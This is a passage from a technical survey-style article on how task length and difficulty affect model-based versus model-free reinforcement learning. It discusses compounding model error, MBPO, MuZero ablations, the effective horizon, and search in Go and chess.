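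No general bound can be lower, because one simple case reaches it exactly. An agent stays forever in a state that gives a reward of 1 per step, but the model wrongly predicts a 1% chance at each step of falling into a state that gives no reward and cannot be left. With a discount horizon of 1,000 steps, the model's estimate of the value is 91 instead of 1,000. In general, the worst-case error reaches about half the largest possible value once ε times the discount horizon reaches 1.

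### Why most models do better

The agent in this example never recovers from its fall and loses all later reward. Ordinary mistakes are milder. If a walking robot's foot lands slightly away from where the model predicted, the robot usually recovers its stride and the difference fades. The simulation lemma also uses the model's largest error in any state, even one the agent never visits. *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (2023) gives a version that averages the error over the states the policy visits in the model, but the horizon is still squared.

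Total variation can also be large when the prediction error is small. If a ball lands at exactly 10 cm and the model predicts 10.01 cm with certainty, the two distributions don't overlap, so the total variation distance between them is 1, the largest possible value.

An agent also needs only a correct ranking of its options, not correct values. Lobel and Parr show that the best policy for the model loses at most twice the value error when the agent uses it in the real environment. It may lose nothing, for instance if the model underestimates every plan by the same amount.

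The worst-case bound for model errors grows with the square of the horizon, while the bound for TD learning grows only in proportion to it. Much of this difference comes from the size of the rewards. If the total reward of an episode can't exceed 1, as when the only reward is 1 for a win, the loss in step 3 is at most ε and the bound for model errors becomes γε/(1−γ), which grows at the same rate as the bound for TD learning. The bounds still don't show which method is more accurate, because ε is a misplaced probability in the first and an error in a value in the second. Worst-case theory alone therefore can't establish that long tasks favour model-free agents.

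When errors are small, the simulation lemma is nearly exact, as the row for 10 steps shows. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) therefore aims to improve how the model learns rather than sharpen the analysis. Most practical work has instead limited how far the agent relies on its model.

### Planning less far

An agent with a poor model can do better by planning over a shorter horizon than the task's, as Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues showed in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* (2015). Their agent estimates a model from data and computes the best policy for that model using a planning discount factor γ. They then score the policy in the real environment using the task's own discount factor (0.99 in their experiments on small random tasks).

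They explain the benefit as protection against overfitting. When γ = 0, the agent takes the action with the highest immediate reward, so errors about what happens next can't affect it. As γ rises, more and more policies are optimal for some possible model, and eventually almost every policy is. With little data, the planner is then likely to choose a policy that fits the accidents of its sample. They prove that, with probability at least 1−δ, the loss is at most

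R_max(γ_task − γ)/((1−γ_task)(1−γ)) + (2R_max/(1−γ)²) · √(log(2|S||A||Π|/δ)/(2n)),

where n is the number of samples for each state and action, and |Π| is the number of policies that could be optimal at that planning discount. The part before the plus sign is the cost of ignoring distant rewards, which disappears as γ approaches γ_task. The part after it is the cost of an inaccurate model, which rises with γ and falls with more data. To keep this cost level while the planning horizon goes from 10 steps to 100, the agent needs at least 10,000 times as much data. The sharper third-power result for tabular tasks suggests about 1,000 times.

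Jiang and colleagues tested this on 1,000 randomly generated tasks with ten states and two actions. The agent learned from 5 to 50 recordings of random play, each ten steps long. The tasks had a horizon of 100 steps, but the best planning discount stayed below 0.65 on average, which corresponds to a horizon of less than three steps. The best discount increased with the amount of data, both on average and in nearly all individual tasks.

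Random tasks of this kind probably exaggerate the benefit. Each action leads to a random mix of half the states, so its influence fades within a few steps and the agent loses little by ignoring the distant future. In Minecraft, an agent that planned three steps ahead would have no reason to collect the extra cobblestone for a furnace. Jiang, Singh and Tewari (2016), in *On Structural Properties of MDPs that Bound Loss Due to Shallow Planning*, later identified properties of a task's rewards and dynamics that limit how much an agent loses by planning less far ahead when its model is accurate.

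Planning fewer steps ahead can help even when the agent has the exact rules. Jiang and colleagues ran a tree search on RockSample, a benchmark in which a robot explores a grid and collects valuable rocks. Episodes lasted hundreds of steps, but the planning depth that earned the most reward was always intermediate and never more than 20 steps. The best depth increased as they raised the number of simulated futures per move from 5,000 to 100,000. With too few simulations, the search estimates the outcomes of each move inaccurately, much as it would with a wrong model.

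The right planning horizon can also differ from state to state. *Learning to Combat Compounding-Error* (2019) uses TD learning to estimate how much error the model accumulates around each state and sets the horizon accordingly, so the agent can plan further where its model is reliable. In every version, though, something other than the model has to account for rewards beyond the planning horizon, such as the learned value function in MuZero and Dreamer.

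### Short rollouts from real states

Another response is to keep the long task but simulate only short stretches of it. Many earlier methods began every rollout at the start of the task, so a task of 1,000 steps needed rollouts of 1,000 steps. In *When to Trust Your Model*, Janner, Fu and colleagues (2019) point out that researchers had tested such methods on shortened versions of the standard benchmarks because errors made full-length rollouts unusable.

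Their algorithm, model-based policy optimisation (MBPO), starts its rollouts from states the agent has really visited:

1. Act in the real environment and store every step.
2. Train seven neural networks on the stored steps, each of which predicts the next state and reward. To simulate a step, pick one of them at random.
3. Choose stored states at random and simulate k steps from each with the current policy.
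4. Train the policy on the simulated steps using soft actor-critic (SAC), a model-free algorithm that learns a Q-function and a policy from stored data.

Real and simulated data have different flaws. The real steps are accurate, but an older policy produced them. The simulated steps come from the current policy but contain the model's errors. Let ε_π measure how far the current policy has moved from the one that collected the data, and ε_m the model's error under the current policy, both in total variation. The guarantee of Janner and colleagues simplifies to this: the policy's true return falls short of its return under k-step rollouts by at most

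2R_max[γ^k ε_π/(1−γ)² + kε_m/(1−γ)].

Each extra simulated step reduces the error from the outdated policy but adds error from the model. The first step is worthwhile if the model error ε_m is smaller than the policy shift ε_π. After k steps, another is worthwhile if γ^k ε_π is larger than ε_m. With γ = 0.99, the best length is 11 steps if ε_m is 90% of ε_π, and 69 steps if it is half.

A stricter form of the bound makes pessimistic assumptions about how the model performs after the policy changes, and its best choice is always k = 0, which means never using the model. Janner and colleagues measured this effect by training models on data from one policy and recording the error as the policy moved away from it. The error rose, but more slowly for models trained on more data, so a well-trained model can be worth using.

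"When to Trust Your Model: Model-Based Policy Optimization" tested MBPO, a model-based method, on simulated robots in standard 1,000-step episodes. On Ant, a four-legged robot, MBPO performed as well after 300,000 real steps as SAC, a model-free method, did after 3 million. More training on real data alone didn't reproduce the gain. On Hopper, a one-legged robot, SAC learned only slightly faster than usual when given a similar number of updates per real step without simulated data.

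Short rollouts worked best. On Hopper, the best schedule lengthened them from 1 step to 15 during training, and a fixed length of 1 step kept much of the benefit. Rollouts of 200 steps worked less well even though the model was still accurate enough to produce them, and rollouts of 500 steps were too inaccurate for effective learning. No task used rollouts longer than 25 steps. When Janner and colleagues replayed one 450-step hopping sequence in the model 1,000 times, the predictions spread out and the regular hopping motion disappeared.

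MBPO shows that compounding error needn't cancel a model's advantage on a task of 1,000 steps. But its model covers at most 25 steps at a time, and a Q-function trained by TD learning estimates everything after that. On a task ten times longer, the model would cover an even smaller share. The results also come from robot tasks that give reward throughout the episode, so they don't test long reward delays.

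Short rollouts from real states remain a standard method. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an introduction to the field, teaches it, with roughly 5 to 20 simulated steps for every real one once the model is reliable. *Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself* (2024) refines the method by adapting rollouts to estimates of where the model is reliable.

### What MuZero's model gets wrong

MuZero seems to contradict all this, because it searches ahead with a learned model and plays very well. Its success could come from the model's accuracy, or from the policy prior and value function that guide the search. He, Moerland and colleagues (2023) tried to separate the two in *What model does MuZero learn?* They trained 30 agents on Cart Pole, which involves balancing a pole on a moving cart, 30 on a version of Lunar Lander without randomness, and 20 on the Atari game Breakout.

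They first compared the total reward the model predicted for a sequence of actions with the total reward from the real environment. For the agent's own policy, the error was close to zero over short sequences and grew steadily with length, even within the 5 or 10 steps over which MuZero trains its model. The error was larger for sequences the agent was unlikely to choose. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, models from early in training also misjudged the better policies that the same agents learned later. This is a serious weakness for planning, since a search can't find a better policy if the model doesn't predict that it is better.

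They then removed the search's usual guidance, replacing the learned prior with a uniform one, which favours no action in advance, and the value network's estimates with random rollouts in the model. The search worked to some extent in Cart Pole, though much less well than the same search with the real rules, and failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout. With the learned prior restored, searching improved on the prior alone in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, but by much less than it did with the real rules. In Breakout it couldn't beat the prior.

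He and colleagues conclude that, besides saving time, the prior keeps the search among actions the agent often takes, where the model is most accurate. In Cart Pole, MuZero's simulated futures had smaller prediction errors with the prior than without it.

The test is harsher than MuZero's normal use. The random rollouts ran for up to 16 steps in Cart Pole, 128 in Lunar Lander and 32 in Breakout, although MuZero had trained its model over only 10, 10 and 5 steps respectively. Random play also reaches states that a trained agent rarely sees. The full MuZero search, which uses the value network, played substantially better than the prior alone throughout training. The experiments show that MuZero's model is unreliable far from the agent's usual behaviour but still useful in search. They cover three fairly simple tasks, and He and colleagues caution that models trained on other signals, such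 as image reconstruction, may behave differently.

### Predicting the distant future in one go

If errors build up because the model's predictions are fed back into it, an agent might avoid them by predicting many steps ahead at once. The temporal difference models of Pong and colleagues make this possible with a Q-function that estimates how close the agent can get to a goal state in τ more steps. With a large τ, the agent can plan over only every tenth or hundredth state. When τ covers all the remaining steps, the agent chooses a single final state and checks whether it can get there in time. The method then applies only to tasks where the final state determines the reward.

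Pong and colleagues tested the temporal difference model on five simulated tasks, including reaching with a robot arm, pushing a puck and walking to a target. A conventional model-based agent, which planned 15 steps ahead, learned quickly but ended up performing worse than the model-free agents on the harder walking and running tasks. The temporal difference model learned at least as fast as the model-based agent and ended up performing at least as well as the model-free ones. On the puck task, it performed worse when the largest τ was too small and learned more slowly when the largest τ was too large.

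The slowdown makes sense because the function's target for τ steps is its own best estimate for τ − 1 steps from the next state. If every update leaves an error of up to ε, the estimate for τ steps can be off by (τ + 1)ε. The agent can make a long prediction without simulating the states in between, but it learns that prediction through a series of estimates whose errors can add up.

*Generative Temporal Difference Learning for Infinite-Horizon Prediction* (Janner, Mordatch and Levine, 2020) introduces the γ-model, which predicts future states without being tied to a goal. Given a state and an action, it outputs a state the agent might occupy at a random later time. Nearer times are more likely, with probability 1−γ for the next step, (1−γ)γ for the one after it, and so on. The value of the action is the average reward over these predicted states, divided by 1−γ. At γ = 0.99, a one-step model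 needs a rollout of 299 steps to cover 95% of this probability, while a γ-model needs a single prediction.

The agent trains a γ-model on recorded steps. For each step, the training example is the real next state with probability 1−γ, and otherwise a sample from the model's own prediction starting at that next state. This is TD learning with states in place of rewards, so the model doesn't depend on any particular reward, and the agent can reuse it for new tasks in the same environment. But the model depends on the policy, because it predicts which states that policy will reach.

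A model trained by TD learning to predict the distribution of future states also inherits TD's errors. If each update leaves the predicted distribution off by ε in total variation, the errors can add up to ε/(1−γ), as they do for values. Multiplying by R_max/(1−γ) to get a value gives εR_max/(1−γ)², which matches the simulation lemma except for one factor of γ. The worst case therefore grows just as fast with the horizon. Here ε is also the error in fitting a whole distribution of future states, which is harder than predicting the next one. Janner, Mordatch and Levine acknowledge that compounding "cannot be eliminated entirely". Their method lets the designer choose how much of it happens during training and how much when the agent uses the model.

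Moving the error into training still makes the model less likely to receive inputs unlike its training data. Each prediction used as a target in γ-model training starts from a state the agent actually visited, whereas a rollout requires predictions from states the model generated. This benefit shrinks if the policy has changed so much that it would no longer visit the states in the data.

The γ-model's results on control tasks don't settle whether this is enough for long horizons. Combined with SAC, it learned about twice as fast as SAC alone and about as fast as MBPO. But that agent's model used γ = 0.8, which looks five steps ahead on average. The agent made one prediction with it, then used an ordinary value function with a discount of 0.99. The value function's estimate still kept 95% of its weight, the same as after a five-step rollout. Janner, Mordatch and Levine also trained a γ-model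 with γ = 0.99 on a simple pendulum, where it could estimate values in a single prediction. They left more complex robots and camera images to future work.

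## The case that difficulty matters more than length

Advocates and critics of learning a model both see a long horizon as the main source of trouble, because errors add up over many steps. On a third view, the trouble depends on how hard each good decision is to find, and the number of steps is a poor guide.

Suppose an agent walks a path of 1,000 steps and chooses between two actions at each one. The right action earns a point and leads on, while the wrong one leads to a dead end with no more points. If the agent remembers its mistakes and guesses at each new step, it will guess wrong about 500 times, so it can finish the path after about 500 episodes.

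Suppose the agent instead faces a lock with only 10 steps, again with two actions at each. Only one of the 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible sequences earns a point, which comes at the end. A failed episode rules out only the sequence tried, so the agent needs about 512 episodes on average. The lock is a hundredth as long as the path but takes about as many episodes to learn. If both double in length, the path takes about 1,000 episodes and the lock about 524,000.

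A model adds almost nothing on the path, because the agent can tell the right action from the immediate reward. In the combination lock, an agent that has to learn its model also gains nothing, since it can't predict a reward it has never seen. But an agent that has the rules from the start can try sequences in simulation, and the number of real attempts it saves doubles with every extra step. So the model-based advantage can grow with length, but only where length makes the right choice harder to find.

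*Horizon Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives the usual argument that length makes tasks hard, which is that the number of possible solutions often grows exponentially with the horizon. The path has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences, far more than the lock, but the agent never has to compare whole sequences because it can learn each step separately.

### Is length hard in itself?

In 2018, Jiang and Agarwal conjectured that long tasks are harder to learn than short ones even when they offer no more total reward. With the total reward in an episode capped at 1, they expected the number of episodes needed to learn a task to grow at least in proportion to the episode length. *Is Long Horizon Reinforcement Learning More Difficult Than Short Horizon Reinforcement Learning?* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2020) disproved this for tasks small enough to store in a table.

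Their algorithm starts with a list of policies long enough to include a nearly optimal one for any task with the given numbers of states and actions. It evaluates a policy by stringing together recorded outcomes. Whenever the policy takes an action in a state, the algorithm uses the next recorded outcome for that action and state that it hasn't already used for that policy. It returns to the real environment only when the records would probably run out. One real episode can therefore help evaluate many policies.

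The bound on the number of episodes grows by a factor of between four and eight when the horizon goes from 100 steps to 10,000, but by a factor of about 32 when the number of states doubles. This fits the two examples. The path has 1,001 states, one for each step plus the dead end. If the lock's state records every turn, the lock has 2,047 states, and each extra step roughly doubles that number. The result doesn't favour model-based or model-free agents, because the algorithm reuses recorded steps much as a replay buffer does. It is also only an upper bound, and it grows faster with the number of states than earlier bounds do.

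The number of states is a poor measure of difficulty in video games, where agents often learn to play well after seeing a tiny fraction of the possible states. A useful measure has to reflect how easily the agent can tell a good action from a bad one.

### The effective horizon

Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023), in *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, wanted to explain why model-free agents that explore at random solve some games and fail completely at others. They based their measure on a simple algorithm for deterministic tasks called Greedy Over Random Policy (GORP), which settles one action at a time:

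1. From the current step, list every possible sequence of the next k actions. With A actions to choose from, there are A^k of them.
2. Try each sequence m times. In each trial, replay the actions already settled, take the k actions, and then act at random until the episode ends.
3. Average the total reward over the m trials of each sequence. Settle on the first action of the sequence with the highest average.
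4. Move to the next step and repeat.

For an episode of T steps, this takes T² · A^k · m steps in the environment. Since m equals A raised to the power log_A m, the total is T² · A^H, where

H = k + log_A m.

The effective horizon is the smallest H with which GORP has at least an even chance of finding the best policy. A decision can be hard because the agent must get several actions right together, which raises k, or because a good action pays off in only a small share of random continuations, which raises m.

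On the path, one trial of each action is enough at every step, because the right action always earns at least one point and the wrong one earns nothing. So k = 1, m = 1 and the effective horizon is 1, however long the path is. The lock's effective horizon is close to 10, its full length. Length still matters because the number of steps GORP needs also grows with T². It needs about 2 million steps for the path and about 100,000 for the lock. Doubling both lengths raises these to about 8 million and 400 million.

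Delaying the reward doesn't change the effective horizon. If the path gives all its points at the end, each trial has the same total as before, so GORP makes the same choices and the effective horizon is still 1. Laidlaw and colleagues count this as an advantage over an older measure, the effective planning window, which is the number of steps an agent must look ahead if it ignores all later rewards. On the delayed path, that window is the whole 1,000 steps. GORP avoids the problem by adding up rewards over whole episodes, but a Q-learner with one-step targets has to pass the reward back one step at a time, as in the corridor example. The effective horizon can therefore understate how hard a long delay is for some model-free agents.

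### Predicting which games model-free agents solve

To test their measure, Laidlaw and colleagues built BRIDGE, a dataset of 155 deterministic tasks: 67 from Atari games, 55 from levels of the procedurally generated Procgen games, and 33 from small MiniGrid grid worlds. Episodes last between 10 and 200 steps, which is short enough for a program to list every state and calculate exactly how good each action is. They trained PPO and DQN on each task for 5 million steps. PPO found the best possible policy in 95 tasks and DQN in 117.

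They then used several formulas to predict how much data an agent would need for each task. For the tasks the agent solved, the correlations below show how closely the ranking by predicted data matches the ranking by actual data. The percentages show how often each formula correctly predicted whether the agent would solve a task.

| What the prediction uses | Correlation, PPO | Correlation, DQN | Right about success, PPO | Right about success, DQN |
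|---|---|---|---|---|
| Episode length and number of actions | 0.24 | 0.15 | 63% | 76% |
| Those two and the number of states | 0.26 | 0.31 | 67% | 77% |
| Effective planning window | 0.69 | 0.58 | 75% | 85% |
| Effective horizon | 0.81 | 0.74 | 86% | 86% |
| How the other agent did | 0.77 | 0.77 | 85% | 99% |

Always guessing that the agent will succeed is right for 61% of tasks with PPO and 75% with DQN, and predictions based on task length and the number of actions are barely better. The effective horizon ranks tasks for one agent about as well as the other agent's results do, although the planning window predicts whether DQN succeeds nearly as well as the effective horizon does. Even with the effective horizon, predictions of how much data an agent needs are typically off by a factor of 31 for PPO and 67 for DQN.

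In 104 of the 155 tasks, looking one step ahead is enough, because the action with the highest average reward when later actions are random is also the best action. PPO solved 77% of these tasks and 29% of the others.

Laidlaw and colleagues changed the difficulty of MiniGrid tasks without changing the best policy. They made 77 versions with extra rewards for progress towards the goal, a technique called reward shaping. They then used the effective horizon to predict how much the amount of data needed would change. The correlation between the predicted and actual change was 0.48 for PPO and 0.35 for DQN. With the planning window, the correlation was lower for PPO (0.20) but higher for DQN (0.70). The effective horizon therefore explains differences between tasks better than it explains the effect of changing one task's rewards.

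GORP settles on a fixed sequence of actions, so it does poorly when outcomes are random. In *The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL Performance in Stochastic Environments*, Laidlaw, Zhu and colleagues (2023) added a 25% chance at each step that the game repeats the previous action, and GORP solved only 26 of the 155 tasks. Their new algorithm, SQIRL, replaces GORP's averages with a neural network that learns the value of each action under random later play. It then improves these values with at most four steps of Q-learning-style updates before picking the best action. SQIRL solved 69 tasks, compared with 96 for PPO and 76 for DQN. It found the best policy in 85% of the tasks where PPO and DQN both did, and in none where both failed. The comparison somewhat favors SQIRL, because the researchers tuned its lookahead and number of trials separately for each task.

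*Random Policy Valuation is Enough for LLM Reasoning with Verifiable Rewards* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2025) applies the same idea to language models. It treats writing the solution to a maths problem as a task in which every word or word fragment is an action and the only reward is 1 for a correct answer. The paper proves that in such tasks it is always optimal to pick the action that would have the best chance of success if all later actions were random. That chance is above zero only if a correct answer is still possible, so an agent that follows the highest chance never rules out a correct answer.

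The lock is hard even though it meets the conditions of this proof. One step of lookahead is enough in principle, but random play after a correct first action succeeds on average only once in 512 tries. He and colleagues avoid this problem by starting from a language model that already makes good guesses. Pre-training helps game-playing agents in the same way, and Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan found that the effective horizon also predicts how much it helps when trials use the pre-trained policy instead of random play.

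Most of this evidence comes from short versions of games, because Laidlaw and colleagues can't calculate the effective horizon without a full list of states. In seven full-length Atari games, they could only compare scores. GORP beat both PPO and DQN in two of those games and one of the two agents in three others. A more important limitation is that none of these experiments included a model-based agent, so they show when model-free agents succeed but not when a model-based agent would have done better.

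### Removing MuZero's search piece by piece

Hamrick and colleagues tested what planning adds by removing parts of MuZero, which searches a tree of futures predicted by its learned model. They chose eight tasks from five domains:

- Ms. Pacman and Hero, two Atari games that researchers commonly think require long-term coordinated behaviour
- Minipacman, a simplified Ms. Pacman with randomly generated mazes
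- Sokoban, a puzzle in which the agent pushes boxes onto targets and one wrong push can make the level unsolvable
- Go on a 9×9 board
- three simulated-body tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite: swinging up and balancing a double pendulum with sparse rewards (Acrobot), running (Cheetah) and standing up (Humanoid)

MuZero uses search for three purposes. It produces the targets that the policy learns from, it chooses the actions that generate training data, and it chooses actions at test time. Hamrick and colleagues trained five versions of the agent. On their scale, 0% is the score of an untrained network and 100% that of the full MuZero. The median scores across the eight tasks were:

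- 46.7% with one-step use of the model, where the agent looks one step ahead to compute learning targets and never searches to act
- 68.5% with search for learning targets only
- 66.7% with search for gathering data only
- 90.3% with search for both, but not at test time
- 100% with search at test time as well

The one-step version is the closest this design gets to a model-free agent, and one could build it with a Q-function alone. Compared with this version, planning roughly doubled the median score, and more than four fifths of the gain came from planning during training. This comparison may overstate the benefit of planning, because Hamrick and colleagues tuned the settings for the full MuZero and reused them for the weaker versions.

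The table lists each task's results and its discount horizon, measured in decisions. The last column is the difference between full MuZero and the version that searches only in training.

| Task | Discount horizon | Search for targets only | Search for data only | Both | Gain from search at test time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | 200 | −0.1 | 27.7 | 32.6 | 67.4 |
| 9×9 Go | no discounting | 48.8 | 34.5 | 55.5 | 44.5 |
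| Humanoid | 200 | 77.3 | 86.2 | 87.7 | 12.3 |
| Sokoban | 100 | 69.4 | 0.0 | 88.1 | 11.9 |
| Ms. Pacman | 200 | 46.0 | 57.7 | 92.5 | 7.5 |
| Cheetah | 200 | 88.8 | 75.7 | 94.8 | 5.2 |
| Minipacman | 33 | 67.6 | 104.9 | 96.8 | 3.2 |
| Hero | 200 | 91.9 | 109.4 | 100.3 | −0.3 |

Only Acrobot and Go gained strongly from search at test time. In Go, search raised the win rate against Pachi, a strong amateur-level program, from 40% to 72%. The two Atari games chosen for long-term behaviour gained little or nothing. Five tasks have the same discount horizon of 200 decisions, yet their gains range from about zero to 67 points, so something else must explain the differences.

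Sparse reward probably explains part of the Acrobot result, since an agent that never searches to choose its actions rarely reaches the upright position. The version that searched only to compute training targets earned no reward. It did earn reward when Hamrick and colleagues also trained the model to reconstruct its observations, which suggests that a poor model was part of the problem too. The pattern was reversed in Sokoban, where searching only to gather data left the agent no better than an untrained network, while searching only to compute targets took it to 69%.

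### Two steps are often enough

Hamrick and colleagues also limited the search tree to a depth of one, two, three or five steps while keeping the number of simulations constant. These agents searched only during training. Depth made little difference in most tasks, and agents trained with two-step trees did reasonably well even in Sokoban and Go. Agents trained with deeper trees still scored higher in those two games, as well as in Acrobot and Ms. Pacman, but lower in Minipacman.

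MuZero can use a shallow search tree because its value function estimates the return after the last step searched. GORP works similarly but estimates that return from random play. In both cases, how far ahead the agent has to search depends more on the quality of that estimate than on the number of steps remaining.

If the value estimate is bad, more search makes things worse. Hamrick and colleagues replaced the tree search in trained agents with breadth-first search, which tries every action before it looks deeper and ignores the policy prior. In Sokoban, with five simulations, the agent tried each of the five actions once and took the one with the highest value. It did much worse than it would have by following the policy prior without search. This happened even with the game's real rules in place of the learned model, so the errors must have come from the value function, which is inaccurate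 for actions the agent rarely takes.

Larger searches at test time rarely helped either. With 625 simulations per decision, the median score was 4.7 points below that of the standard search, though scores on Acrobot and Sokoban improved slightly. Using the real rules at test time raised the median by only about 2 points. Ms. Pacman was an exception, with a score that more than doubled, but the real simulator also tracks when the ghosts will stop being edible, which the player can't see. Full-size Go is an important counterexample, because more search does help there.

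### New mazes

Hamrick and colleagues also examined whether planning helps in unfamiliar mazes. They trained Minipacman agents on 5, 10 or 100 mazes and then tested them on new ones, some from the same generator and some with a different, hand-designed layout.

Search with the learned model gave very slight gains up to 125 simulations per move, then the score dropped sharply. Search with the real rules helped more, especially for agents that had trained on few mazes. But the scores levelled off far below what an agent gets by training on the new mazes directly, and started to fall at 3,125 simulations. A perfect model couldn't make up for a policy prior and value function trained on too few mazes.

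Hamrick and colleagues add that if the policy and value function did work in new mazes, it would be unclear whether the agent needed a model there. But the experiment covers one small game, and a planner that relies less on what the network learned in the old mazes might do better.

All of these results come from one algorithm. The tasks were mostly deterministic and fully visible to the agent, and each agent learned a single task. Hamrick and colleagues also suggest that popular test environments may not require much reasoning, in which case we should expect small gains from planning. Most importantly, they never varied length alone. Acrobot and Cheetah differ in their bodies, their goals and how often they give reward, so comparing them can't show what would happen if one of them lasted longer.

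### What length still costs

Longer tasks take more resources to practise, even if difficulty matters more. *Elastic Horizon* (2026), which presents a method for training language-model agents, also distinguishes length from difficulty. Going through a list takes many calls to other software but is easy, while a hard question may take a single step. The method still adjusts the number of steps, because that determines the resources needed for training.

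*What makes math problems hard for reinforcement learning* (2024) trains a PPO agent to simplify algebraic expressions through a series of allowed moves. The agent can't solve any problem that needs more moves than the step limit, but a high limit slows training considerably. Varying the limit during training helped PPO solve some problems that a simple greedy search couldn't.

Assigning credit to early decisions is a more serious problem. If the only reward comes at the end, more steps mean more decisions share one score, which doesn't show which of them mattered. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), which covers this problem in language models, points out that a choice of strategy in the first turn may have effects that appear only many turns later. But it also rejects a simple rule based on length, because the noise in PPO-style updates depends on how the agent's actions vary together,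 the baseline it compares rewards with, and which episodes it sees.

*When Do Skills Help Reinforcement Learning?* (2024) has separate measures for how hard it is to find a reward at all and how hard it is to learn from the experience afterwards. In the lock, the reward is hard to find. In the path with delayed points, learning is hard, at least for a one-step Q-learner. A model can help with learning once the agent has seen a reward, but it helps with finding one only if it can predict something useful about places the agent hasn't been.

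### Where the views part

The three views imply different effects from changing only a task's length. If length matters mainly because Q-learning accumulates errors in its values, the model-based advantage should grow with the horizon. If it matters mainly because errors in the model compound, the advantage should shrink, and the model-free agent should do better on long enough tasks. If difficulty matters instead, the advantage should stay the same as long as choosing the right action is no harder in the added steps than in the old ones. Testing this would require lengthening a task without changing its decisions, for example by adding more rooms of the same kind, and training both kinds of agent on every version. Neither BRIDGE nor the MuZero experiments did this.

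They also disagree about whether planning helps mainly in training or when the agent acts. In Hamrick and colleagues' experiments it helped mostly in training, which suits an agent like Dreamer that never searches when it acts. But planning when acting produced large gains in Acrobot and Go. If long tasks require careful reasoning when the agent acts, a policy network trained on a planner's output should fall further behind the planner as tasks get longer, but it should keep up if most decisions are easy once the agent has learned good values.

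The remaining disagreement is about whether a model-free agent's success on a long task is a sign that it plans internally. The BRIDGE results weaken that inference. In about two thirds of the tasks, an agent can play perfectly by learning how well random play turns out after each action, which it can do from experience without planning. The more informative cases are tasks like the 15 that PPO solved even though this shortcut fails. A few steps of lookahead solve those too, but over millions of training steps PPO may have learned a policy that picks the same actions without looking ahead. The score doesn't show whether an agent does this or looks ahead each time it acts.

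## Board games and Atari

Atari episodes are far longer than games of Go. Schrittwieser and colleagues cap an Atari episode at 30 minutes, or 108,000 frames, and MuZero picks an action every fourth frame, so it can make up to 27,000 decisions in an episode. A game of Go lasts a few hundred moves. Yet search adds far less to an Atari agent than to a Go program, the opposite of what we would expect if search helped more in longer games.

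### One Go network, with and without search

The cleanest measurement comes from AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 program that learned Go through self-play and searched with the exact rules. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, trained it for about 40 days on 29 million games. They then ran a tournament that included AlphaGo Zero, earlier programs, and AlphaGo Zero's network without search, which played the move with the highest prior probability. Every program that searched had five seconds per move.

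| Player | Hardware | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero | 4 TPUs (Google's AI chips) | 5,185 |
| AlphaGo Master, which beat top professionals 60–0 online | 4 TPUs | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Lee, which beat Lee Sedol in 2016 | 48 TPUs | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Fan, which beat the European champion in 2015 | 176 GPUs | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Zero's network, no search | not given | 3,055 |

A 200-point Elo lead means winning about three games in four. The 2,130-point gap between AlphaGo Zero and its network without search would mean that the network wins about one game in 200,000. Nobody can check that by direct play, and the figure depends on the chain of programs rated between them. The network is still a strong player, and by its rating it should score about 37% against AlphaGo Fan, which used search and 176 GPUs.

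Both versions of AlphaGo Zero have the same weights, so their training and data are identical. One runs the network once per move, and the other searches for five seconds. The comparison therefore measures what search adds during play. It doesn't compare a model-based agent with one that never had a model, because the network learned to predict the move probabilities that search produced. In an earlier, shorter training run, Silver and colleagues used 1,600 simulations per move over 4.9 million games. If a game takes 200 moves, that is more than 1.5 trillion simulations to train the network.

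Some of the computation used for search could be used to improve the network instead. Switching to a newer type of network, the residual network, raised AlphaGo's rating by over 600 points, and merging its separate policy and value networks added about 600 more. But all the programs in this test used search, so the gains could be different for a network playing without it.

AlphaGo Zero learned most standard Go concepts quickly but learned ladders much later. A ladder is a sequence of forced captures that can run across the whole board, and human beginners learn it early. Each step is easy to work out, but the result can depend on a single stone on the far side. A player can easily find the result by reading the moves one by one, while a network without search has to predict it from the current position. This suggests that search is hardest to replace when the result depends on a long sequence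 of moves.

### Thinking for longer

Schrittwieser and colleagues tested whether a learned model can support much deeper search than it was trained with. They trained MuZero on Go with 800 simulations per move, which takes about 0.1 seconds, then gave the trained program up to 10 seconds per move, or about 80,000 simulations at the same speed. MuZero kept improving with more time and matched AlphaZero, which searched with the exact rules, across the whole range of search times.

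Longer searches did not hurt MuZero in Go, even though its model had trained only on sequences of five steps, so compounding error does not always outweigh the benefits of planning. But Go is a favorable case, because the board shows nearly everything that matters, each move changes it in a fixed way, and the policy prior steers the search towards the kinds of moves the model has seen most.

### When a longer game makes search more valuable

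Search probably matters more in longer games when a single mistake can lose. Suppose a player makes a losing mistake on 1% of moves without search and 0.1% with it. Over 30 moves, the chance of avoiding a losing mistake is 74% without search and 97% with it. Over 150 moves, the chances are 22% and 86%. Search therefore raises the chance by 23 percentage points in the shorter game and 64 in the longer one, although it reduces the error rate per move by the same amount in both.

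The argument is weaker when points add up through the game. If each mistake loses the player a few points and play goes on, a game five times as long has about five times as many points to win and to lose, so the player with search ends up ahead by the same percentage.

In Go, search at test time added more playing strength on the full board than on the 9×9 board, where games are shorter. Hamrick and colleagues measured a gain of about 235 Elo points on the 9×9 board, compared with 2,130 for AlphaGo Zero on the full board. This is consistent with search helping more over longer horizons, but the comparison is rough. The two studies used different agents and opponents, and the small-board agent used only 150 simulations per move. A larger board also offers more moves at every turn, so game length alone can't explain the difference.

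### Chess networks that play at a glance

In more recent chess programs, a single pass through a large network can replace much of the search. In 2024, researchers at Google DeepMind trained a network with 270 million parameters on positions from 10 million games. It learned from about 15 billion move scores produced by Stockfish, a conventional chess engine that searches deeply. The network plays the move it scores highest, without explicitly looking ahead. It reached a rating of 2,895 in fast games on the website Lichess, which is grandmaster level, though it remained weaker than Stockfish.

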